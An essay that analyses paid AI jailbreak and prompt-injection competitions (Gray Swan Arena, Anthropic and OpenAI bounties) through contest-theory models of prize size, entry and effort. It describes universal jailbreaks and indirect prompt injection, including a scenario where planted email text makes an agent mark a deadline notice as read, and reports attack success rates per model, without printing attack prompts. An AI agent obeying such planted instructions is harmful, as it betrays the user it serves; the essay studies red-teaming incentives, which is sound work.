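# Do contest theory's predictions about prize size and difficulty hold for paid AI jailbreak competitions?

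## How paid jailbreak competitions work and which contest model each resembles

In a paid jailbreak competition, a company or government institute offers money to outsiders who can make an AI system break its own safety rules. Many of the public ones run on the Arena, an online platform that the Pittsburgh security company Gray Swan opened in September 2024. Its sponsors have included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute. AI developers also run their own competitions, often by invitation. Prize money has grown quickly, from $40,000 in Gray Swan's first championship to $300,000 in the one it opened in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

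Economists would call these events contests, meaning competitions in which entrants spend effort to win a prize and do not get that effort back if they lose. A sponsor could use contest theory to predict how doubling the prize or making the target harder to break would affect turnout and the number of successful attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize for one kind of attack on its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. In the same announcement, it added a newer target, GPT-5.6. Because the prize and the target changed at almost the same time, their effects are hard to separate, which is a common problem with evidence in this area.

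### What entrants are trying to do

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a chemical weapon, and often add filters. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply anyway. People who look for jailbreaks with the model owner's permission are called red-teamers.

Universal jailbreaks are worth much more than narrow ones, which depend on the details of one question, so the attacker has to start again for the next. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique that works across a wide range of prompts. A judge can't check "a wide range", so sponsors use a fixed list of forbidden questions and count a jailbreak as universal only if it gets detailed answers to all of them. Anthropic's first bounty for its classifier safeguards had ten questions, its public demonstration in February 2025 had eight,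 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty had five.

Prompt injection is a related attack on AI agents, which are models that can use tools to read email, run code or buy things. Agents follow instructions they find in text and are poor at telling whose instructions count, as Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) explains. A prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make an agent break its instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the agent will read, such as a web page. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also uses the name agent hijacking. In an ordinary jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in an indirect injection the user is an innocent victim who may never notice the attack, as Dziemian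 (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. In one competition scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and text planted in a marketing email makes it mark a critical deadline notice as read.

Competitions on jailbreaks and on prompt injection use the same prize structures, and "jailbreak competition" here covers both.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts. It is easy to misread because organisers count attempts differently. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition on indirect prompt injection that Gray Swan held in late 2025. Each time an entrant tried an attack and saw the response, it counted as a chat. It became a submission only if the entrant then asked for a verdict. The entrants produced 271,588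 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the success rate was 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission.

A competition that Gray Swan and the UK institute held in the spring of 2025 has the same problem. Gray Swan (2025) divided breaks by chats and reported rates between 1.47% and 6.49% for the 22 targets. The research paper on the event, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also has a breakdown by type of attack, with an average of 12.7%. An overall rate cannot be higher than the weakest target's 6.49%, so the breakdown must count or weight attempts differently.

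### Four ways of paying

The most familiar format is the ranked leaderboard. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, which opened in December 2024, teams attacked a simulated email assistant across 40 levels, each a different combination of model, defence and email-retrieval setup. A live scoreboard ranked the teams, and the top four won $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. A fifth-placed team would have won nothing, however many levels it had solved. This is close to what economists call a rank-order tournament, which pays by relative position and where both luck and effort decide the ranking. If luck played no part and the highest effort always won, it would be an all-pay contest. Entrants in a tournament care about the gap to the next team rather than their absolute score. The sponsor pays the same $10,000 however well the defences hold.

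A sponsor can instead pay for the first break of each target. Gray Swan's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Arena* (2024) opened 25 anonymous models to all entrants at the same time and paid $1,000 to the first person to break a given model on any three harmful requests. Within four days, entrants had broken 22 of the 25. This format most closely resembles a race in contest theory, which ends when someone succeeds rather than on a set date, as a tournament does. Once someone has broken a target, further work on it can't win that prize.

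In the championship, Gray Swan doubled the bounty to $2,000 for the last five unbroken models, so the larger prize was offered only for the hardest targets. Comparing the $2,000 models with the $1,000 ones would therefore make it look as if more money makes people slower.

Contests that pay for passing a series of levels are harder to match to a contest model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper about filters on an AI model's inputs and outputs, describes one. Entrants faced eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level, and an automated grader showed whether an answer had enough harmful detail to pass. Anthropic offered no cash at first. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Passing seven levels earned nothing, so the levels only showed progress, and the prizes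 combined a pass/fail test with a race to finish first. This is probably best described as a staged pass/fail search, though a sponsor that paid for each level would be running a rather different contest.

The last format drops the meter and the ranking and leaves a single bounty, a payment promised for a finding that meets stated conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all five questions, starting from a clean chat and without setting off moderation. Anything less might earn a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion. (An earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty*, had ten questions and a second prize of $10,000 for the first team to answer them all with several jailbreaks.)

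This is a pass/fail search, and there is a small economic literature on almost exactly this situation. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, model a group of people whom a sponsor invites to look for an object that each of them may or may not find. A simpler version appears in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024), a paper on software bugs. Everyone who decides to search finds the bug with the same probability *q*, independently in the simplest case, and if several people find it, a random draw decides which of them gets the prize *v*. With *n* people searching, the chance that somebody finds it is

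$$1-(1-q)^n$$

and since each searcher is equally likely to end up with the money, each can expect

$$\frac{v\,[1-(1-q)^n]}{n}$$

before subtracting the cost of their time. Suppose 100 people search and each has a 1% chance. The bounty gets claimed with probability 63%, and a $25,000 prize is worth about $158 to each of them. Doubling the prize doubles that to $317, but only while *n* stays at 100. If the larger sum draws in more searchers, each one's share shrinks again, and Gersbach and colleagues show that inviting more people can even lower the chance of a find.

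The model fits real bounties imperfectly. They usually go to whoever reports first, which the model approximates with a random draw, and nobody knows *q* for a new target. Some bounties are also not strictly pass/fail. Anthropic's standing program pays up to $35,000 on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the extracted answers are.

### Most large events mix the formats

The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided the spring 2025 competition's $171,800 prize fund into five pots. The competition introduced new targets and new forbidden behaviours in four weekly waves.

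| Pot | What earned the money | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| $86,000 | A high rank by number of distinct breaks, in a wave or overall | Rank-order tournament |
| $45,000 | Any break, which earned an equal share of a $15,000 pool | Shared pool |
| $25,800 | Being first to break one target on every behaviour in a wave ($300 each time) | Race |
| $10,000 | A top-20 rank for finding harmless requests that a target refused | Rank-order tournament |
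| $5,000 | Being among the first 50 newcomers to score a break ($100 each) | Race with 50 winners |

Entrants competed for several prizes at once. The overall winner earned $7,332, of which only $2,000 was for coming first, while the fourth-place entrant earned $9,262. The top five all finished with 924 breaks, so speed decided their order. The event had 22 targets and 44 behaviours, and 924 is 21 times 44, so the leaders had probably run out of things to break. If so, the contest among them had become a race.

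The shared pool does not fit any of the three models well. It resembles a contest that splits a fixed prize in proportion to output. In another $40,000 event, Gray Swan set aside $3,000 for each target and divided it among the breaks. Entrants broke the easiest target 1,723 times, for $1.74 a break, and the hardest 271 times, for $11.07 a break. This split was useful because pay per break rose with difficulty without anyone having to guess the difficulty beforehand. But entrants could not know the final rate in advance, since it depended on how many breaks everyone else found.

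### Entry, effort and success

When a sponsor says that a competition "worked", it could mean that many people came, that they tried hard, or that they broke things. Contest theory is mainly about the first two. A line of arithmetic ties them together:

successful attacks = entrants × attempts per entrant × attack success rate

For the indirect prompt injection competition this is 464 people, times about 585 chats each, times 3.2%, which gives the 8,648 successes.

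Entry is the decision to take part, and the sensible measure is the number of people who make at least one attempt. Published figures often measure something else. The Arena community of about 15,000 that Kahn mentions is the membership of its Discord chat channel; almost 2,000 people took part in the spring 2025 event. Anthropic reported 339 jailbreakers in its demonstration, but 339 is also the number who passed the first question, so the figure apparently omits people who tried that question and failed. OpenAI vets applicants to its biology bounties, so turnout there depends on the company's choices as much as on interest in the prize.

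Entrants' effort can be measured in hours or in attempts, and the two can diverge because an attempt may be a quick tweak or the product of an afternoon's thought. Anthropic estimated 3,700 hours of work across more than 300,000 chats, or about 44 seconds per chat. Chats were also spread very unevenly around the average of 585 per person, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on their results. More effort doesn't guarantee success either. The red-teamers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) worked for over 1,700 hours on a later Anthropic defence without finding a universal jailbreak that matched an undefended model's detail on all eight questions.

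Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the sponsor's rules. In the indirect injection competition, an attack generally had to cause the harm and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. The public program that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks and accepts a prompt injection only if the result is reproducible at least half the time. Stricter rules like these lower the success rate even if the attackers, target and prize money stay the same.

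The strength of the target matters even more. Thirteen models took part in the indirect injection competution under one prize scheme. Gray Swan hid their names and shuffled the labels for each entrant, so nobody could pick a model for its weak reputation. Most of the models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. The success rate per chat ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's rate and its number of attackers. The shared prize scheme cannot explain this seventeenfold gap. The comparison is not a clean experiment, since entrants could switch targets at any time and Gemini received 19,600 attempts against 12,000 for Opus, but uneven attention seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. Later tests point the same way. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four newer models under identical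 conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two withstood the attacks, and the other two were broken for under $300 each.

A high success rate may only mean that the target was weak, and a prize may have worked even if the rate is low. In the indirect injection competition, breaks rose roughly linearly with attempts for every model. If that pattern holds more generally, a prize that draws more attempts will increase the number of breaks but not the success rate, unless it also attracts better attackers.

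Comparisons over time are even less reliable. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024 clever red-teamers could usually break even the well-defended models within about a day. He said that targets have since become much more robust, and that fewer people are now able and willing to attack them. Prize money rose more than sevenfold over the same two years. To isolate the effect of prize money, a sponsor would have to keep the target fixed and vary the prize, preferably at random. No sponsor appears to have published such a trial. The organisers have mostly had other aims, and *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship* gave the main goal as ranking the models by security. The indirect injection competition has become a regular event, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but its organisers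 planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in every round.

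## What contest models predict about prize size, effort and entry

Without a trial that varies the prize, readers need a prediction of what a bigger prize should do before they can interpret the records of past competitions. Three standard economic models give fairly exact predictions, and they differ mainly in how much luck decides the winner. Luck plays no part in an all-pay contest. In a Tullock contest, effort works like buying lottery tickets, and in a rank-order tournament, the modeller can adjust the amount of luck.

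In all three models, entrants care only about money and judge their chances correctly, and somebody always wins. The last assumption is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a universal jailbreak bounty may go unclaimed, so that case needs separate treatment.

### All-pay contests

In a simple contest model, two equally able people compete for a prize *V*. Each chooses an amount of effort without seeing the other's choice and pays *c* per unit, and whoever chooses more wins. The unit is whatever the ranking counts, such as hours, attempts or successful breaks. If the prize is $10,000 and an hour costs $50, neither person will work more than *V/c* = 200 hours, because beyond that they would lose money even if they were certain to win.

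There is no single best number of hours. If one person were sure to work 80, the other would work 81 and win, and the first would then want to work 82, or not bother at all. The contest only settles down if both are unpredictable. Write *G(x)* for the probability that the rival works less than *x* hours. Someone who works *x* hours then earns, on average,

$$V\,G(x)-c\,x$$

An entrant will only mix between different amounts of work if they all pay equally well. Doing next to nothing costs nothing and almost never wins, so it earns zero, and every other amount must earn zero too. Setting the expression to zero gives

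$$G(x)=\frac{c\,x}{V}$$

which means that every amount between 0 and *V/c* is equally likely. On average each person works 100 hours. Together they put in *V/c* = 200 hours, worth $10,000, to win $10,000, and their expected profit is zero. Total effort doubles if the prize doubles and halves if the cost per hour doubles.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) proved in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that total effort is still *V/c*, and profit still zero, with any larger number of equal entrants. But the model predicts little about how many of them will compete, because with three or more there is a range of stable outcomes. With three, for example, all might always compete, two might compete while the third does nothing, or the third might sit out half the time.

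It has more to say about who competes when people differ in skill. Suppose the second entrant needs twice as long as the first to make the same progress, so a unit of effort costs the stronger one $50 and the weaker one $100. The weaker entrant will never go above 100 units, which would already cost the whole prize. So the stronger one can win for certain with 100 units, at a cost of $5,000, and clear $5,000. Every other amount that the stronger entrant might choose has to pay $5,000 as well, including an amount barely above zero. But that tiny amount wins only if the weaker entrant has stayed out altogether. For it to earn $5,000 from a $10,000 prize, the weaker entrant must stay out half the time. In general, with costs *c*₁ for the stronger and *c*₂ for the weaker,

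$$\text{probability that the weaker entrant stays out}=1-\frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

In this example, the stronger entrant averages 50 units of effort and the weaker one 25, for a total of 75. Two entrants both as slow as the weaker one would have produced 100. Replacing one of them with a more skilled entrant lowers total effort by a quarter, because the weaker entrant often gives up and the stronger one then doesn't need to work as hard to win.

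Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used this kind of discouragement to explain why so few people lobby for political favours and why they spend so little compared with what is at stake. If all the entrants differ in cost, only the two with the lowest costs compete.

In the two-person model, the size of the prize doesn't affect how likely the weaker contestant is to enter, but doubling it doubles both contestants' effort. Both results assume that the contestants know each other's abilities, which may be roughly true of regulars on a platform with a public leaderboard but is surely false of newcomers.

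### Tullock contests and the decision to enter

The economist Gordon Tullock's model, which he devised to study lobbying, gives everyone who makes an effort some chance of winning. An entrant's chance is their share of all the effort in the contest, so someone who does 10% of the work wins 10% of the time. If an entrant puts in *x* and the others together put in *Y*, the entrant can expect

$$\frac{x}{x+Y}\,V-c\,x$$

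One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by *Y*/(*x*+*Y*)². It is worth adding as long as that gain, times the prize, is more than *c*. With *n* equal entrants, *Y* is (*n*−1)*x*, and solving for the point where gain and cost are equal gives

$$x=\frac{(n-1)\,V}{n^2\,c}$$

Each entrant wins the prize with probability 1/*n*, so subtracting the cost of effort from *V/n* leaves an expected profit of *V/n*². With two entrants, each expects to make a quarter of the prize, compared with nothing in an all-pay contest. Entrants compete less hard here because luck also affects who wins, so an extra hour of work no longer guarantees the prize.

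Profits attract more entrants. Corcoran (1984), in *Long-run equilibrium and total expenditures in rent-seeking*, added free entry to Tullock's model, with people joining until nobody expects to gain from it. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2010), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, work out a version in which everyone can either enter or take a sure payment *F* elsewhere. *F* can just as well stand for a fixed cost of entering, such as the time it takes to register, read the rules and set up tools. People enter as long as *V/n*² covers *F*, so the number of entrants is

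$$n=\sqrt{V/F}$$

rounded down to a whole number. (If someone is exactly indifferent, assume they enter.)

Suppose that entering costs $100 and an hour of work costs $50. A $40,000 prize, the size of Gray Swan's first, then attracts 20 people, and a $160,000 prize attracts 40. The table shows how the hours worked change when one number is changed at a time.

| Case | Entrants | Hours each | Total hours |
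|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 prize | 20 | 38 | 760 |
| $160,000 prize | 40 | 78 | 3,120 |
| $40,000 prize, hours cost $100 | 20 | 19 | 380 |
| $40,000 prize, entering costs $400 | 10 | 72 | 720 |

Quadrupling the prize doubles the number of entrants. The reward elasticity of entry, calculated with logarithms because the changes are large, is therefore log 2 / log 4, or one half, which means that a 1% larger prize brings about 0.5% more entrants. At that elasticity, the more than sevenfold growth in Gray Swan's prize money would have multiplied entry by about 2.7 if nothing else had changed.

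Entrants also work about twice as long for the larger prize, even though they face twice as many rivals. Total effort therefore roughly quadruples, as the prize does. In an invitation-only contest, the sponsor fixes *n*, so total effort can rise only through hours per person, which increase in exact proportion to the prize.

The elasticity of one half assumes that the hundredth hour of work improves an entrant's chances as much as the first. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) allows for diminishing returns. If an entrant's weight in the lottery grows only with the square root of their effort, a large contest uses up about half the prize in effort, which leaves more to attract entrants. Using the paper's formula with the same $100 entry cost, a $40,000 prize draws about 200 entrants and a $160,000 prize about 800. Entry rises in full proportion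 to the prize, and each person does about $100 worth of work at both prize levels. So a bigger prize could bring a moderately bigger group of people who work much harder, or many more people who each do only a little work. Total effort responds to prize size in about the same way in both versions.

Some entrants surely want to win for its own sake. Morgan and colleagues also consider people who care about how much more they earn than the others. In a fixed group, such people would together spend as much as the prize is worth trying to beat one another. With open entry, fewer of them would join, and those who did would still earn roughly what they could have earned outside the contest.

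### Why a harder target may not put people off

The formula for entry doesn't include the cost of effort, *c*. In the table, doubling the cost of an hour cuts each entrant's hours from 38 to 19, but 20 people still enter. Because they all cut back by the same proportion, each still has a 1 in 20 chance of winning and still spends $1,900 worth of time, so the expected profit from entering doesn't change.

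A harder target can leave the total hours people spend unchanged. Suppose that the sponsor improves its safeguards and every break now takes twice as long, for everyone. If the contest counts breaks, people produce half as many, so the total hours stay the same. The sponsor would see the difference in the number of breaks, but not in the number of people or hours. The number of attempts should also hold steady, unless the harder target changes how long people think between attempts.

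Difficulty can still deter people, as one might expect, but only through something other than *c*.

Difficulty may raise the fixed cost of entry. An entrant might need a week of reading before making a sensible first attempt on a well-defended model, while a weak one might fall to a casual prompt on the first evening. In the table's last row, entering costs $400, and the number of entrants drops from 20 to 10. Those who remain work almost twice as long because they have fewer rivals, so total hours barely fall.

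Difficulty can also widen the gap between skilled and unskilled entrants. Lotteries have a reputation for welcoming the unskilled. Luo, Kanhere and colleagues (2017), in *Crowdsourcing with Tullock Contests*, recommend the Tullock format for crowdsourcing partly because everyone who takes part has some chance, whereas an all-pay contest drives out all but the strongest. Cornes and Hartley's results suggest that this advantage shrinks as the contest grows. In their model with constant returns, an entrant's share of the total effort *X* is

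$$1-\frac{c_i\,X}{V}$$

or zero if that is negative. From this one can work out when a weaker person gives up. Against two strong entrants, the weaker one stays out only if their costs are at least double. Against 20 strong entrants, costs about 5% higher are enough. The prize cancels out of this condition, as it did in the all-pay contest. A bigger prize could even make things worse for weaker entrants by attracting more strong ones, provided that enough strong ones exist.

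I think the diminishing-returns version is the better guide to who shows up at an open competition.

When returns grow with the square root of effort, the first hour yields a lot, so nobody drops out completely. Less skilled contestants make a few attempts, and more skilled ones do most of the work.

Differences in entrants' costs lower total effort mainly when few people compete. In a two-person Tullock contest, entrants with equal costs together spend half the prize on effort. They spend 44% of it if one has twice the other's costs, and 17% if one has ten times the other's costs. Cornes and Hartley show that this loss disappears in large contests, where the most efficient entrants make nearly all the effort and have similar costs.

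Finally, if the target is harder, there may be no winner. None of the formulas so far includes that possibility, and it could change the answer a good deal.

### Rank-order tournaments

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) argues that a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president because the higher salary is a prize that motivates everyone still competing for the job. In the paper's model, two people each produce a score equal to their effort *x* plus random luck. The higher score earns *W*₁ and the lower one *W*₂. Effort costs *C(x)*, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the one before.

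An entrant gains from an extra point only if it turns a loss into a win, which is most likely when the two are nearly level. Write *g*(0) for the probability density of a tie, meaning the amount by which one more point raises the chance of winning when both have made the same effort. Equal entrants keep working until

$$(W_1-W_2)\,g(0)=C'(x)$$

where *C′(x)* is the cost of the next point. If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each person, then

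$$g(0)=\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}$$

so twice as much luck makes each point worth half as much.

For example, first and second prize in Microsoft's email competition differed by $1,000. With that gap, if the standard deviation of luck is 20 points, one more point raises the chance of winning by 1.4 percentage points, which is worth about $14. If the next point always costs 50 cents times the points already scored, both entrants stop at about 28 points. They would stop at 14 if either the standard deviation of luck or the cost of each point doubled. With a $2,000 gap, they would stop at 56.

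How strongly effort responds to the prize depends on the shape of the cost curve. Here the cost of the next point rises in proportion to the score, so doubling the prize gap doubles effort. If that cost rose with the square of the score, doubling the gap would raise effort by only about 41%. Red-teamers who are running out of ideas may well be on a steep part of the curve, where more money buys little extra work.

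Jailbreak competitions involve a lot of luck. The same attack can fail on one try and work on the next, and an automated judge can make mistakes. But luck affects the ranking and entrants' incentives only if it differs between entrants. Lazear and Rosen point out that an error that affects everyone equally doesn't change the ranking, so a judge that is equally too strict with all entrants doesn't change their incentive to work.

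A sponsor should leave some luck in the contest. Lazear and Rosen's solution exists only if chance plays a large enough part. With too little luck, a small lead almost always wins, and entrants go back to trying to outguess each other. Baye and colleagues note that the tournament turns into the all-pay contest as luck vanishes, and so does a Tullock contest as its rules increasingly favour the biggest effort.

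In the model, effort depends on the gap between the prizes, so adding $1,000 to both makes entering more attractive but leaves effort unchanged. Gray Swan's $100 awards for newcomers probably worked similarly, since they gave people a reason to join but no reason to keep going after their first success.

In these models, unequal ability discourages both the stronger and the weaker entrant, because when one is far ahead, an extra point is unlikely to change the result. Lazear and Rosen show that people won't sort themselves into the contests that suit their ability. If there is one league for the able and another for the less able, each with suitable prizes, everybody prefers the league for the able. Organisers then have to use credentials or past results to decide who gets in, which is one reason a sponsor might vet applicants even if it could afford to pay all of them.

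### One prize or several

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how a contest organiser should divide £100 between first and second prizes, and suggested a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, call his answer somewhat arbitrary because he never specified the organiser's goal. In their model, the organiser wants to maximise total effort. The number of entrants is fixed, the highest effort wins, and each person knows their own ability but only the general spread of everyone else's. This assumption about ability suits an online crowd of strangers better than the assumption, in the all-pay model with known abilities, that everyone knows how able the others are.

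Moving money from the first prize to the second makes the most able entrants work less hard, because they lose less by coming second. Entrants of middling or low ability work harder, because second place is the prize they have a realistic chance of winning. Whether total effort rises depends on which effect is larger, which in turn depends on the cost of effort.

A single prize produces the most total effort, whatever the spread of abilities, if each extra unit of effort costs an entrant the same as the last one or less. Moldovanu and Sela give an example with three entrants whose costs per unit are drawn uniformly from between 0.5 and 1. By their formulas, splitting the single prize into two equal ones lowers total effort by about 15%.

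A second prize can produce more total effort than a single prize when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The ablest people are then working so hard that adding more effort is very hard for them, so cutting their reward reduces their effort only slightly. The others find it easier to add effort, so they respond more to a prize. When the cost of effort rises with its square in the same example, the best division is roughly 63% for first place and 37% for second, which produces about 4% more total effort than a single prize. Charging an entry fee to keep out the least able can't replace the second prize, because any fee lowers total effort in this example.

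It is unclear which kind of cost applies to red-teaming. In the indirect prompt injection competition, breaks rose roughly in line with attempts, which suggests constant costs. But that pattern is for all entrants combined, and a person's two-hundredth attempt may be more tiring than the first even if it is just as likely to succeed.

*Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (Chawla, Hartline and Sivan, 2011) studies a sponsor who can use only the best entry and so cares about its quality rather than total effort. A company that needed a single universal jailbreak to learn from might be in this position. When quality is proportional to effort, giving the winner all the prize money produces the best top entry of any split fixed in advance. A sponsor who wants many different attacks, for instance to train a model against them, is closer to Moldovanu and Sela's organiser and has more reason to consider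 several prizes.

These results are for prizes that the sponsor fixes beforehand. If the reward depends on how well the winner does, a smaller reward or a higher cost may increase effort, according to a model mentioned in *Optimal Prizes for All-Pay Contests in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Luo, Kanhere and colleagues, 2018). Some bounties pay on a sliding scale, so the predictions below are less certain to apply to them.

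### Predictions to test

All of these assume that somebody is sure to win and that nothing else about the contest changes.

1. A larger prize raises total effort roughly in proportion, an elasticity of about one. The response is weaker if each further hour is much more costly than the last.
2. Where anyone can join, a larger prize also raises entry. The elasticity is about one half if every hour counts equally, and closer to one if the first few hours count for much more than later ones.
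3. The more a larger prize raises entry, the less it raises effort per entrant. The two elasticities should add up to about one. In an invitation-only contest with a fixed group, effort per entrant should show the whole response.
4. Making the target harder by the same factor for everyone lowers the number of breaks but leaves entry and hours unchanged.
5. A higher fixed cost of entering reduces the number of entrants, with an elasticity of about minus one half, and those who remain work longer.
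6. Weaker entrants work less or stay away when they face much stronger ones, and a larger prize alone does not bring them back. In small contests, a wide gap in skill also lowers total effort.
7. More luck in the scoring lowers effort, as long as the luck differs between entrants.
8. Effort depends on the gaps between prizes. Adding the same sum to every prize increases entry but not effort per entrant.
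9. Splitting a prize shifts effort from the ablest entrants to those of middling and low ability. Total effort falls if costs are constant and may rise if they increase with effort.
10. With open entry, people earn about as much on average from the contest as they could have earned elsewhere in the same time, whatever the size of the prize.

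## What the theory predicts when the task may be too hard for anyone

The models discussed so far assume somebody always wins. A universal jailbreak bounty pays in full only for a complete success, so it may go unclaimed.

The sponsor of a jailbreak competition also has a different goal from the sponsor in most contest theory, who wants as much effort as possible, even in the few models where everyone can fail. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) studies contests that pay nobody who falls short of a minimum standard. One of its examples is the 2004 race for driverless cars held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The best car covered only 7.32 miles of the 142-mile course, but DARPA wanted to speed up work on the technology, so the effort was still useful to it. For a sponsor like that, the best standard in the model is a level of performance that contestants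 commonly reach.

A company testing its safeguards can't choose the standard that way, because the standard has to reflect what would be dangerous. The company wants to learn whether a jailbreak exists, and hours of failed attempts are useful mainly as evidence that none does.

### Who enters a pass/fail bounty

The model below is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. It adds a cost of entry to the simple search model described earlier, with *p* as each entrant's chance of success and *V* as the prize. Taking part costs everyone the same amount *k*, which covers all the work they will do. People keep entering as long as

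$$\frac{V\,[1-(1-p)^n]}{n}\ \ge\ k$$

where *n* is the number of entrants and 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ is, as before, the chance of a find. The table sets *k* at $500. People who would exactly break even enter.

| Each entrant's chance of success | Entrants at $25,000 | Entrants at $50,000 | Chance of a find at $25,000 | Chance of a find at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 99 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
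| 5% | 45 | 99 | 90% | 99.4% |
| 3% | 29 | 94 | 59% | 94% |
| 2% | 1 | 80 | 2% | 80% |
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1% |

With an easy target, doubling the prize roughly doubles the number of entrants, an elasticity of about one. The elasticity was one half in the Tullock model with constant returns, because people in that model also respond to a bigger prize by working longer. The sponsor gets almost nothing for the extra $25,000, since 49 people were already nearly certain to find the jailbreak.

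If each entrant has a 2% chance of success, the same doubling raises entry from 1 to 80 and the chance of a find from 2% to 80%. If each has a 1% chance, it attracts a single person. How much entry responds to the prize therefore depends on how hard the target is, which a sponsor with a new target doesn't know. Based on these numbers, OpenAI's prize increase from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026 could have had almost any effect on turnout.

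The first entrant has no rivals and expects to earn *pV*. Nobody enters until that covers *k*, so the smallest prize that attracts anyone is *k/p*, or $25,000 at 2% and $50,000 at 1%. Below that threshold, a larger prize has no effect. Just above it, entry climbs steeply. At 2%, a $27,500 prize attracts 10 people and a $30,000 prize attracts 19. When a target is hard, rivals rarely find anything, so each additional one barely reduces anyone else's expected winnings, and a slightly larger prize covers many more people's costs.

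If *p* is small, the chance of a find depends almost entirely on how far the prize exceeds that threshold. Write *m* for the expected number of entrants who succeed, which is *np*. Entry then stops roughly where

$$\frac{1-e^{-m}}{m}=\frac{k}{pV}$$

and the chance of a find is 1 − *e*⁻ᵐ. A prize of one and a half times the threshold gives a 58% chance, twice the threshold gives 80%, and three times gives 94%. To keep the same chance on a target that is half as likely to break, the sponsor has to double the prize. At 1%, it would take $100,000 and 159 entrants to get back to 80%.

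Turnout is a poor guide to difficulty. With a $25,000 prize, halving each entrant's chance of success from 10% to 5% reduces turnout by only four entrants, because their rivals are also less likely to succeed and somebody still nearly always wins. This is close to the earlier result that a harder target needn't put people off. But once it becomes doubtful that anybody will win, turnout collapses within a narrow range of *p*.

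The model assumes people can see how many others have entered, which they usually can't. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyzes a related contest with more potential players than the prize can support. Each player enters with some probability, set so that entering breaks even on average. Applied here with a large pool of potential entrants, this gives about the same average turnout, roughly 80 at 2% and $50,000.

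The threshold is sharp partly because everyone in the model has the same cost and the same chance of success. If some people have a lower cost of time or better ideas, they enter first, and the number of entrants rises more gradually.

### When there may be no jailbreak to find

The predictions so far assume that any entrant might succeed, but a model could be so well defended that no amount of searching within the rules would break it. Gersbach and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their search model, where entrants discount the prize by the chance that the object exists. If there is a 50% chance that a jailbreak exists, and a 2% chance of finding it if it does, a $50,000 bounty attracts one person, compared with 80 if a jailbreak were certain to exist. The sponsor would have to offer $100,000 to attract 80 people again.

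Those extra people make the result more informative even if nobody claims the money. If 80 people have searched and failed, the probability that the model is breakable falls from 50% to about 17%, compared with 49.5% if only one person has. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the sponsor also knows how many people seriously tried.

People who work on a target for weeks also learn from their own failures. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, model this for innovation prizes. Nobody knows at the start whether success is feasible. If it is, every hour of work has the same small chance of success, whoever does it, and successes are independent. If it isn't, everyone fails. Entrants become more pessimistic with every fruitless hour and stop once the belief that success is feasible falls to

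$$\frac{c}{\lambda V}$$

where *c* is the cost of an hour and λ the hourly rate of success on a feasible target. After *A* hours in total, the chance that somebody has succeeded is

$$p_0\,(1-e^{-\lambda A})$$

where *p*₀ is the initial belief that success is feasible. It can never exceed *p*₀, whatever the prize.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the task is possible, each hour of work costs $50, and an hour of work on a possible task has a 0.8% chance of success. Then nobody starts work for a prize of $12,500 or less.

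| Prize | Total hours before people give up | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 137 | 33% |
| $50,000 | 243 | 43% |
| $100,000 | 339 | 47% |

The first doubling of the prize raises total effort by 77% and the second by only 39%, whereas in the standard models effort rises in proportion to the prize. By the time people are close to giving up, most of them think the target is probably unbreakable, and a larger prize doesn't change that belief.

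If the first person to succeed wins the whole prize and everyone hears of the success immediately, the number of entrants doesn't change these totals. A failed hour is equally discouraging no matter who worked it, so a group of ten stops after the same combined number of hours as a group of a thousand.

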